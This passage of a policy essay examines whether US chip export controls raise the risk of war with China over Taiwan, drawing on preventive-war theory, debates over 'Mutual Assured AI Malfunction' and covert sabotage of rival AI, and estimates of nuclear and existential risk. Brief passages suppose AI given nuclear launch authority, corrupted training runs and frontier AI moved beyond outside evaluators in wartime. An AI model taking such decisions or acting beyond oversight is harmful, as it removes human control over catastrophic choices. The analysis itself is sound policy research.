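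Chinese military flights near Taiwan were less frequent in 2026 than in 2025. Antena 3's *Amenințarea în jurul Taiwanului crește* (2026), a Romanian news report, reports 2,335 Chinese military aircraft near Taiwan by early November, about 49% fewer than in the same period of 2025. China's naval presence grew over the same months. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, counts 294 flights in November, the highest monthly total of 2026 but 27% below November 2025.

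These daily figures allow a crude check on whether China responds to chip controls with military pressure. The United States announced the remote-access rule on 16 November. From 14 to 20 November, China flew only about four aircraft a day near Taiwan, far fewer than at the start of the month. It was hosting a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that week, which may have kept the number down. China flew larger patrols on 21 and 27 November, but it had flown similar ones on 4 and 12 November, before the announcement. The figures show no sign of a military response, although a government would be unlikely to show a change in its war plans within two weeks.

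The Straits Times reports that American officials think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely. They cite the purges of China's military leadership, which have delayed its preparations, and Beijing's hope that Taiwan's 2028 election will produce a friendlier government. They think Xi still wants his forces to be able to take the island by 2027, but that is a target for readiness, not a date for an attack. In March 2026, US intelligence agencies said that China had no plan to invade in 2027 and preferred to gain control of Taiwan without force. Trump said in 2025 that Xi had told him China would not invade while he was president.

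None of these assessments gives a probability, and none of the officials' reasons involves chips. The officials expect the danger to rise if the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which stresses Taiwan's separate identity from China, wins again in 2028. The party doubled its top local offices from five to ten in elections on 28 November, and Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, concludes that this improves its chances in the national vote.

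The controls could affect the risk of war more in 2028 than they do now. China's chip shortage will probably be near its worst by then, leaving it little access to Taiwan's best chips. The United States will probably still depend on Taiwan's factories, so China could do great harm to American AI by stopping production. If the DPP wins Taiwan's presidential election that year, China would also have its strongest political reason to attack.

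## Could a widening AI gap provoke a preventive attack?

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AI was about to give the United States overwhelming power, they might attack American data centres or Taiwan's chip factories while they still had a chance of stopping it. Export controls could strengthen that motive by widening the gap between the two countries. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. The main reason to doubt that China would attack is nuclear weapons, which make war extremely dangerous for both sides and may protect even a much weaker country from domination.

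### Why well-informed states might still fight

Governments can go to war because each is unsure how the other would fare, but war can also break out when neither side is mistaken about anything. James Fearon showed why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A state that is growing stronger may promise not to use its new strength against its rival, but nobody can force it to keep that promise later. The rival may prefer to fight while its chances are still good, even though both states would do better under a lasting settlement. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 article by Robert Powell as the standard example of how a shift in power can cause war.

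Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region, and the winner of a war would take all of it permanently. One state has a 50% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance from next year onwards. War would do it lasting damage worth 0.1 a year. It discounts the future, valuing 1 next year at 0.9 today, so 1 every year forever is worth 10 to it.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year, worth 4.0 in total. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year the rival need only offer what the declining state could then expect from fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a year. Those later shares are worth 0.9 today, so the best possible peace is worth 1.9. That is less than the 4.0 it expects from fighting, so the state attacks. Its rival would promise more to avoid the war, but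 would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

Now suppose nuclear retaliation raises the cost of war to 0.45 a year. Fighting now is then worth only 0.5 to the state. Fighting later would be worth less than nothing, so the rival would not have to offer anything after the first year. But having the whole prize for one year is still worth 1, which is more than fighting now, so the state keeps the peace.

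| Situation | Value of attacking now | Value of the best possible peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls to 20% next year, war costs 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.9 | Attack |
| The same fall, war costs 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Peace |
| Chance of winning falls by 3 points a year for ten years, war costs 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.3 | Peace |
| Chance of winning falls to 20% next year, but the state is sure to keep 0.4 of the prize, war costs 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 | Peace |

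The third row has the same total loss of power as the first, but spread over ten years. A rival can make up for a small loss each year by giving the declining state a larger share of that year's prize, but not for a sudden large loss, because it has only one year's prize to give before the balance changes. Much of the disagreement about AI and war is therefore about whether AI would shift power gradually or all at once.

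### How the controls could raise or lower the danger

In AI, China would be the declining state. The controls increase its expected loss of power, and may make that loss look more permanent, because China needs foreign machinery and memory to catch up. How much this matters depends on how close China already is to attacking. In the example, with a war cost of 0.1, an expected fall in the chance of winning from 50% to 45% is too small to justify an attack, but a fall to 40% is enough. If Chinese leaders expected AI to change little, or thought a war would be ruinous, a somewhat wider gap would not change their decision.

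Clare suggested in 2022 that the controls could also make war less likely by delaying the point at which China overtakes the United States. Established powers have been tempted to attack rising ones before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Other theorists think the rising state is more likely to start the war, once it has nearly caught up and has a real chance of winning.

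Delaying a sudden loss of power does not remove the danger of a preventive attack. If a state expects the loss in five years rather than one, it can wait and attack in the fourth year. The delay helps if something changes in the meantime, such as the two countries reaching an agreement, or if it makes the shift in power gradual.

A large and stable lead may be fairly safe, which fits Oneal and Russett's finding that disputes are rarer when one country is much stronger. The risk of a preventive attack comes when the lead is growing quickly or the weaker side expects it to. Controls that open a gap long before AI decides military power are therefore less provocative than controls that widen it when superintelligence seems close. By that reasoning, the 2022 ban was better timed than the tightening of late 2026, although Chinese leaders may not think superintelligence is close even now.

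### What would make leaders consider an attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to AGI in a working paper for RAND. They examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in their framework:

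- the kind of shift in power that a state expects;
- how well an attack or another preventive measure would work;
- how much it would cost;
- whether the state thinks that conflict with its rival is inevitable, or that the rival will make extreme demands once it is stronger.

Export controls widen the expected AI gap, and they may persuade China's leaders that the United States means to keep China weak. They have little effect on whether China could destroy American data centres or how the United States would retaliate.

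According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely if they also believe that these changes will come quickly and that the first country to get AGI will keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to adapt and less reason to panic.

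The best argument for the controls is that AI may soon be decisive and that China must not get it first. But Chinese leaders who also believed that AI may soon be decisive would be more likely to attack. Clark sees a similar dilemma in all AI policy, because explaining to governments how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to use force.

Burdette and Demelash also found that states are relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This suggests that the United States would be the more likely attacker if it built AGI first and saw China about to follow. Export controls could reduce that danger by giving American leaders a way to hold China back without force. Those leaders might then be less tempted to attack while the controls were working well than if China neared AGI despite them.

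So far, Chinese leaders do not seem to hold the beliefs that could lead to a preventive attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 RAND essay, Mazarr writes that most reports agree that Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage soon. They expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

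But they think this could change if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take that risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. Mazarr's account of Chinese opinion may already be somewhat out of date, because he wrote it before the summer of 2026, when Amodei says AI began to advance drastically faster.

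*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides a little evidence on how officials might react. It describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American president. The participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company believed it had reached AGI and wanted government support. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about the safety of AI itself were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

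The exercise supports the idea that beliefs about AGI matter more than the facts of a crisis, since everyone faced the same one. But it was not a controlled experiment, and participants who already favoured a hard line on China may have been quicker to believe in a first-mover advantage. Participants were also advising an American president, so their choices are only indirect evidence of what Beijing would do.

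### Would rivals sabotage each other's AI?

A state could attack without going to war, by hacking a rival's data centre, corrupting a training run or damaging a power supply, and it might hope to avoid detection. In the terms of the example, sabotage is tempting because the attacker would lose so much less than in open fighting.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will launch preventive attacks, ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres, whenever a rival makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. They reason that if the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. They expect the threat of attack to deter every state from making such a bid.

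They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in it. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make those data centres more transparent.

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the controls are useful only up to a point. A lead over China would be safe only until Chinese leaders saw it as a bid for dominance, and extending it further would invite sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues do support strict controls on AI chips, but to keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states, which they think is in the interest of both China and the United States.

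Mazarr repeats the main objections to MAIM that he had already made with two RAND colleagues. They do not find the threat credible, because without nuclear weapons neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be too poor to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A country might also hope to reach superintelligence before its rival could act, and then use it to block the attack. If both sides were ready to strike on ambiguous evidence, a misreading could start a war that neither wanted.

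Mazarr also disputes the comparison with the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other would always have enough weapons left to retaliate. MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

If sabotage could not stop a large AI programme, leaders would have less reason to try it, and a widening gap would be less dangerous than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose. But leaders might overestimate what sabotage could achieve, or try it because it was cheap. If a cyberattack failed and the victim traced it to its source, the attacker would be just as far behind and would face a more hostile rival. If an AI gap did lead to a major war, it would probably be through this kind of escalation rather than a deliberate decision to start one.

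In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both choose sabotage although cooperation would produce the most economic growth. He then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. The players have more reason to cooperate once he includes shared dangers, such as the misuse of AI or the loss of control over it.

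Root's conclusions depend on payoffs that he assumes but does not demonstrate, and states with strong reasons to sabotage one another have often held back for fear of retaliation. His last result matters more for policy. It suggests that convincing both governments that AI itself is dangerous could make an attack less likely, while convincing them only that it is powerful could make one more likely.

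### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

China has much less to fear from falling behind if its nuclear weapons will still protect it. To remove that protection, the United States would need either a first strike that destroyed all of China's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against any that survived. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make the oceans "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, locate every mobile missile launcher, or make missile defences far better.

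In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Fearon doubts that AI could achieve either. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. The attacker could never rehearse it under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

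Destroying every launcher would require near-perfect reliability. If an attacker must destroy 100 launchers and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9% chance against each, its chance of destroying them all rises to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one launcher survives to fire at a city.

The defender can also make the task harder by building decoys, moving its launchers at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack on those systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

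Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course in flight or travel among large numbers of decoys, and a country can deliver a nuclear bomb without a missile. He points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them. Russia has responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own.

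North Korea shows how much protection a small arsenal can give. The United States has a far larger economy and thousands more warheads, but North Korea's weapons still make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear power. In the worked example, having nuclear weapons is like guaranteeing the declining state a share of the prize after it weakens. If it is sure of more than a third of the prize each year, it has no reason to attack, even when war would do little damage.

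He does allow that AI could weaken existing nuclear forces for a while, and that restoring them could be risky as well as expensive. In a crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike. AI could also help with more limited aims. For example, if China got much better targeting first, it could use it against American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The controls would make that less likely.

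Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can know the limits of superintelligence. They compare people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this kind of reply, arguing that if AI may do anything physics allows, there is no basis for choosing one policy over another. He adds that an AI that could brainwash a country's generals would create far larger problems than the loss of that country's nuclear deterrent. This is a good reason not to base policy on the assumption that AI will have unlimited powers, but it does not show that such powers are impossible.

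Leaders might still act on a false belief. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike would have failed. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can count planes and missiles but have no reliable way to measure AI, which makes such mistakes more likely.

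Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race could be safer. The controls discourage that openness, because a Chinese company that relies on smuggled chips has good reason to hide how much computing power it has. Brundage disagrees about speed because he thinks a fast race leads developers to neglect safety and security.

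If Fearon is right, the controls are less likely to provoke a war, because China could fall well behind in AI without losing its independence. But the same argument weakens part of the case for the controls. A Chinese lead in AI would not let China conquer the United States either, so there would be less reason to make large sacrifices to prevent one. The arguments about misuse and loss of control would remain. Fearon worries most that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

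### Making an attack harder or less tempting

According to Mueller, a country can avert an attack on its AI by making the attack unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, or offering its rival something better than attacking. Retaliation is a weak threat against covert sabotage, since the victim may not know who was responsible.

Burdette and Demelash recommend making attacks harder. If building AGI depends on very large data centres, they suggest spreading the work over many protected sites so that losing a few would not stop it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts the resilience of the American AI industry ahead of winning the race. Mazarr recommends combining resilience with a formal promise by each country not to attack the other's AI programme. He also wants the United States to keep investing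 in AI so that it does not fall far behind.

Resilience works without trust, but it takes years to build, and a rival that expected the data centres to become invulnerable might attack before they did. It also doesn't make the leader's power less frightening. A government that could not stop the leader's AI might try to protect itself in other ways, for example by letting computers make decisions about nuclear weapons.

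### Can the leader promise not to use its power?

Patell and Guest propose what they call restraint, meaning that the United States would decide not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if its AI made that easy. The aim is to convince Chinese leaders that falling behind would not destroy their country. The United States could keep its lead and continue developing AI, so restraint is compatible in principle with the export controls.

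A promise is credible if the other side believes the state will keep it. A state can make its promises more credible with costly signals, which are actions that require sacrifices an insincere state wouldn't make. For example, a government that mobilises its troops in a crisis shows that it is willing to make sacrifices to get its way. A government can also "tie its hands" by making a promise publicly, so that breaking it would damage the government's reputation. Patell and Guest also suggest measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave.

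The other way is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its rivals. This would be more reliable than a signal of good intentions because it would still hold if those intentions changed. The United States has given up some power in this way before. At several points in the Cold War, it designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

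Restraint may not have to be perfect, because Chinese leaders are unlikely to be sure they face such a threat. They may doubt that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use that advantage to destroy China. They may also expect to catch up later, in which case the promise only needs to hold until then.

In the worked example, these doubts could decide whether the declining state attacks. With a war cost of 0.1, it attacks only if it thinks the chance of a sudden loss of power is above about 22%. If it gives each of the three conditions a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the combined chance is about 34%, so it attacks. If reassurance lowers only the last figure, the chance that its rival would use the advantage, to 40%, the combined chance falls to about 20% and the state does not attack.

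Export controls could make that reassurance harder to achieve. Chinese officials might doubt that a country trying so hard to keep China behind has no wish to dominate it. American officials could reply that the controls have limited military purposes, but this would be less convincing if their president also described AI as a contest with only one winner.

Patell and Guest identify two problems that weaken any such promise. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might no longer restrain it after AI had greatly increased its power. If AI made the country many times richer, it could easily pay a fine that seems enormous now. Damage to its reputation might not matter much either, because other countries punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation.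 American voters might not object to a broken promise that benefited them. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to accept restraint until it had the power to ignore it.

The second is the type shift problem: a country's intentions can change. China might trust the current American president but fear the next one, or fear that the same president would become more aggressive once domination was possible. If each of the next three presidential elections had a 20% chance of producing a leader who would break the promise, the chance that none of them would produce one is 51%. A working foreclosure guarantee would solve this, since a later president could not undo it. But some of the mechanisms that might work best depend on technology that does not yet exist.

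## How much existential risk would a US–China war carry?

A war between the United States and China would be very unlikely to kill everyone. Surveys suggest it would raise the chance of human extinction by at most about 0.3 percentage points based on nuclear experts' estimates, and at most about 0.02 points based on skilled forecasters' estimates. The greater danger is probably that a war could push governments to build advanced AI faster and less carefully. But a war could also stop the factories that make most AI chips. That might delay dangerous AI by years, so a war could reduce one kind of existential risk while increasing others.

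For a war to cause an existential catastrophe directly, it has to begin, turn nuclear, grow into a large exchange, and leave civilisation unable to recover. Published estimates suggest that each of the last three steps is unlikely even if the one before it has happened.

### From fighting to a nuclear catastrophe

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear policy experts and 41 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1% to 18.5%.

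The researchers then asked how these forecasts would change if certain events happened by 2030. One was fighting between the United States and China that killed more than 500 people in a year, which the experts thought 10% likely and the superforecasters 6%. If it happened, the median expert would multiply their forecast of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 1.8, and the median superforecaster would double theirs. That would raise the experts' figure from 5% to 9% and the superforecasters' from 1% to 2%.

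Both groups also estimated the risk of catastrophe if a country deliberately detonated a nuclear weapon by 2030, other than in a test. The experts' estimate rose to 20% and the superforecasters' to about 7%, so both groups expected most nuclear attacks to kill fewer than 10 million people. If all the extra risk from US–China fighting comes through deliberate nuclear use, these estimates imply that the fighting would lead to such use about 27% of the time for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

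These inferences are rough, because they combine the median answers of different people. Only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters answered the questions about China, and few participants came from East Asia. They considered both what an outbreak of fighting would cause and what it would reveal about the world, so their answers may overstate its effect. On the other hand, a full-scale war over Taiwan would be more dangerous than a clash that killed 500 people.

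Participants with low estimates pointed out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that leaders want to survive, and that killing 10 million people would probably require attacks on major cities. Those with high estimates worried about new military technology, weaker arms control agreements and misunderstandings in a crisis. Past wars give some support to the second group, because leaders have often failed to keep them small. According to *Great power conflict*, a profile by Stephen Clare for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the median war between states since 1816 killed 8,000 people in battle, but the average was 334,000 because a few wars grew enormously.

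### Why extinction is much less likely than catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which teams of forecasters tried to persuade one another about existential risks. By the end, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and nuclear experts gave 8%. For nuclear extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, superforecasters gave 0.074% and nuclear experts 0.55%.

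The experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but more than seven times theirs for extinction, so much of their disagreement is about what would happen after a nuclear war. The superforecasters' figures imply that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, and the experts' figures imply about one in 15.

| Step | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
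| US–China fighting leads to deliberate nuclear use | 27% | 18% |
| Added chance of more than 10 million deaths if a country uses a nuclear weapon | 15% | 6% |
| Added chance of more than 10 million deaths because of the fighting | 4% | 1% |
| Chance of extinction if nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 7% | 2% |
| Highest added chance of extinction that these figures allow | 0.3% | 0.02% |

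The last row is an upper limit because it treats every catastrophe that kills 10 million people as one that kills a tenth of humanity (about 800 million). Even so, the inputs are unreliable. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. The superforecasters Williams and colleagues surveyed two years later gave only a 1% chance that they would kill 10 million people by 2045. The second event should be more likely, since any war that killed 800 million people would also kill 10 million. The five extra years explain little of the discrepancy. The groups were not identical, and the first made its forecasts a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Superforecasters have also proved their skill mostly on questions that resolve within six months.

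Other estimates vary even more. The Forecasting Research Institute lists several for nuclear war. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe by 2120. A 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and a 2015 estimate by Pamlin and Armstrong was 0.005%. These figures cover the risk from all nuclear wars over about a century, not the risk from a single war with China.

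The main reason for low estimates is that people live almost everywhere. A war between great powers would mostly hit the northern hemisphere, and nobody would have a reason to bomb remote Pacific islands. If a war killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would remain, roughly the population of Germany. Humanity has also recovered from very large losses. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and Genghis Khan's conquests killed perhaps 9.5% over two decades.

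### The dispute over nuclear winter

A nuclear war could cause famine even in countries that took no part in it. Nuclear explosions over cities would start fires, and a hot enough fire could carry soot into the stratosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere it can stay for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground, which could make harvests fail. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that researchers largely agree on this chain of events but disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

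*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is the National Academies' independent review of the evidence, requested by Congress. It proposes four scenarios for future researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 nuclear explosions. China has several hundred warheads, so the 400-explosion scenario is probably closest to a large exchange with the United States. The review includes no modelling of its own and no estimate of how much any of these wars would cool the planet.

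It is hard to predict the effects of a nuclear war with much confidence. Researchers know little about how much material in a modern city would burn, whether separate fires would merge into a firestorm, or how rubble burns after a blast. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have ready to use. Some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, although reviewers thought about half was more likely. The National Academies found the most uncertainty about the fires and about how people would respond, with more added at every step in between.

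Ross observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at Livermore and Los Alamos, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, tend to predict much less. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons affects their scientists' judgement. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament instead suspected the researchers who predict a nuclear winter, because many of them have campaigned for arms control. Knowing either side's motives would not establish how much soot would rise. A United Nations panel plans to report on the subject in 2027.

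The death toll from even a severe nuclear winter would depend on how people changed what they grow and eat. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of the research, stresses that the longer-term effects depend on this adaptation, which could include turning to foods that could replace failed crops. The review recommends field trials under simulated nuclear-winter conditions because the evidence is still thin. Adaptation would also require some countries to keep functioning governments and continue trading.

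### Are the low estimates too confident?

80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over the next hundred years. Combined with the superforecasters' 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe, this implies that only about one such catastrophe in 400 would end humanity's future. That figure is so low that even a small chance of error could raise it substantially. If there is a 5% chance that the usual arguments for survival are badly wrong, and a fifth of nuclear catastrophes would be existential in that case, that alone would raise the figure to one in 100.

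Nobody can check these estimates against experience. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that any probability of extinction is deeply uncertain because extinction would require events that have been extremely rare or have never happened. A war could also combine several dangers. For example, survivors without power stations, hospitals or trade might face an engineered disease that one of the armies had released. Clare thinks humanity would eventually rebuild after a collapse, but that rebuilding could take a very long time and another disaster might strike first.

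The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to battle deaths in wars since 1816 and extended it to wars far larger than any in the data. He estimated that any given war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of causing extinction, which adds up to about 1.5% over a century with 50 wars. Clare considers this too high, because a war that caused extinction would have to be more than 100 times as deadly as the Second World War, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before then. But the model also leaves out civilian deaths, and most of its data come from wars without nuclear weapons.

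Clare estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that war will seriously damage humanity's long-term future this century, and a 45% chance of a major great-power war by 2100. If nearly all of the danger comes from such wars, each would carry an existential risk of about 0.1% to 4%. This is higher than the figures for nuclear extinction because it also covers biological weapons, weapons that do not exist yet, and lasting political damage. The top of the range is forty times the bottom, and Clare says that nobody knows the true risk.

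### How a war could make AI more dangerous

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century would disappear if great-power war were impossible. He put the total risk at one in six, so the threat of war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his figure for nuclear war alone. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* similarly calls competition between the most powerful states one of the biggest drivers of existential risk. Both assessments are matters of judgement, and both include the effects of hostility that never leads to war.

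AI is an important reason to think the indirect risk is larger. If AI carried a 10% existential risk in peacetime, a war that raised it to 10.3% would add as much risk as the table's highest figure for direct extinction, and a war could raise it by much more.

Governments at war would have strong reasons to put AI into weapons and command systems before testing it properly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten the time available to respond and make failures harder to correct. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded that work. Rendall and colleagues add that a country losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which partly automated a retaliatory strike, is a precedent. An enemy could also trick such an AI or break into its computers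 undetected.

The same pressure would affect the laboratories that build the most capable models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a technology race, enmity makes disaster more likely, and countries at war might easily see an enemy's victory as no better than a disaster. A government that expected to lose might also deploy an AI it knew was unsafe.

A war would probably move frontier AI into secret government programmes. Outside evaluators would lose whatever access they had, and employees could go to prison for warning the public. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how secrecy can hide accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade, so other governments could not learn from the accident.

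A single national programme could have some safety advantages, however. It would end the race between American companies, which currently limits how much time the leader can spend on safety. A government could also guard a model against theft better than a company can, and order a halt without worrying about market share. But it probably wouldn't order one during a war, since the enemy would still be working on its own AI.

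A war would also damage cooperation on safety. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States to protest American conduct over Taiwan, although the two countries were at peace. The same year, after Russia invaded Ukraine, its delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons, according to 80,000 Hours. A war between the United States and China would do far more damage, and the distrust could last for decades. War would also make emergency communication more valuable. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey thought that a secure network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe by a quarter.

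Wars also change which governments have power. The Allied victory in 1945 helped democracy spread, but a different outcome could have left fascist states in control of much of the world. The victor in a war fought with advanced AI might be able to use surveillance to keep power permanently. Even a democracy could grant its leaders emergency powers that they never give up. Clare guesses that the risk of lasting political damage is about as large as the risk of extinction, though he stresses how hard it is to tell.

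### How long would AI stall without Taiwan's factories?

Nearly all of these dangers depend on AI development continuing through the war. It might slow sharply, because Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. A long blockade could stop the factories even if none were hit, because Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel and its chipmakers need foreign chemicals and spare parts.

The 2021 industry study that estimated the cost of losing Taiwan's contract chipmakers also estimated that replacing their capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Three years seems optimistic, since TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and did not reach volume production there until the end of 2024. Governments might build faster in wartime, but they would all want the same Dutch and Japanese machines at once, and many of the engineers who know how to run them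 might be unable to leave Taiwan.

The delay to AI would be shorter than the interruption in chip supply. Suppose deliveries of advanced chips stopped for three years and then resumed at their old level and rate of growth. AI would fall three years behind if its progress depended only on compute. If half the progress came from better methods, and researchers kept finding them at the same pace, the delay would be a year and a half. It could be somewhat longer, because researchers need chips to test new methods.

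A crash programme could remove most of this delay for the country that ran it. If the US government took over every American data centre for a single project, that project would have about eight times as much compute as OpenAI. At the recent rate of growth, an eightfold increase takes a little over two years. Seizing every data centre would badly disrupt the economy, but governments have accepted great disruption in past wars. If AI could already do much of the work of AI research, progress would also depend less on new chips.

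### Could a war offset part of its own harm?

A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories could slow AI, which might give researchers time to make the technology safer. If AI is one of the largest existential risks, that delay could offset part of the existential risk the war added.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI carries a 10% existential risk in peacetime, that wartime haste and secrecy raise this to 12%, and that the war adds 0.3 percentage points through direct extinction. The total rises by 2.3 points. If the loss of chips then gives researchers enough time to cut the AI risk by a tenth, to 10.8%, the total rises by only 1.1 points, about half as much. If wartime conditions had raised the AI risk only to 10.5%, the same one-tenth cut would have left total existential risk slightly lower than before the war.

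That second result depends on assumptions that probably wouldn't hold in a war. Extra time makes AI safer only if people use it for safety work, and many researchers would be working for the military instead. Alignment research also needs chips, so the chip shortage would slow it too. A war that began after the first superintelligence was built would not delay it.

The delay could even make AI more dangerous once it ended. Developers would keep improving their methods during the shortage, so capabilities might jump when new factories opened and those methods could run on far more chips. Governments would have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady. A sudden jump is also the kind of power shift most likely to tempt a rival to attack.

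Even if the offset were real, it would not make a war acceptable. A war that killed 100 million people could leave existential risk unchanged, yet those deaths would matter as much as any others. On the experts' figures, the four extra percentage points of nuclear risk amount to at least 400,000 expected deaths, not counting people killed by conventional weapons, hunger or the collapse of trade. Governments can slow AI without killing anyone, by regulating their own companies or agreeing limits with each other. Researchers could make much better use of time gained this way than of time gained through war.

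## Do the controls help or hinder an agreement to slow AI?

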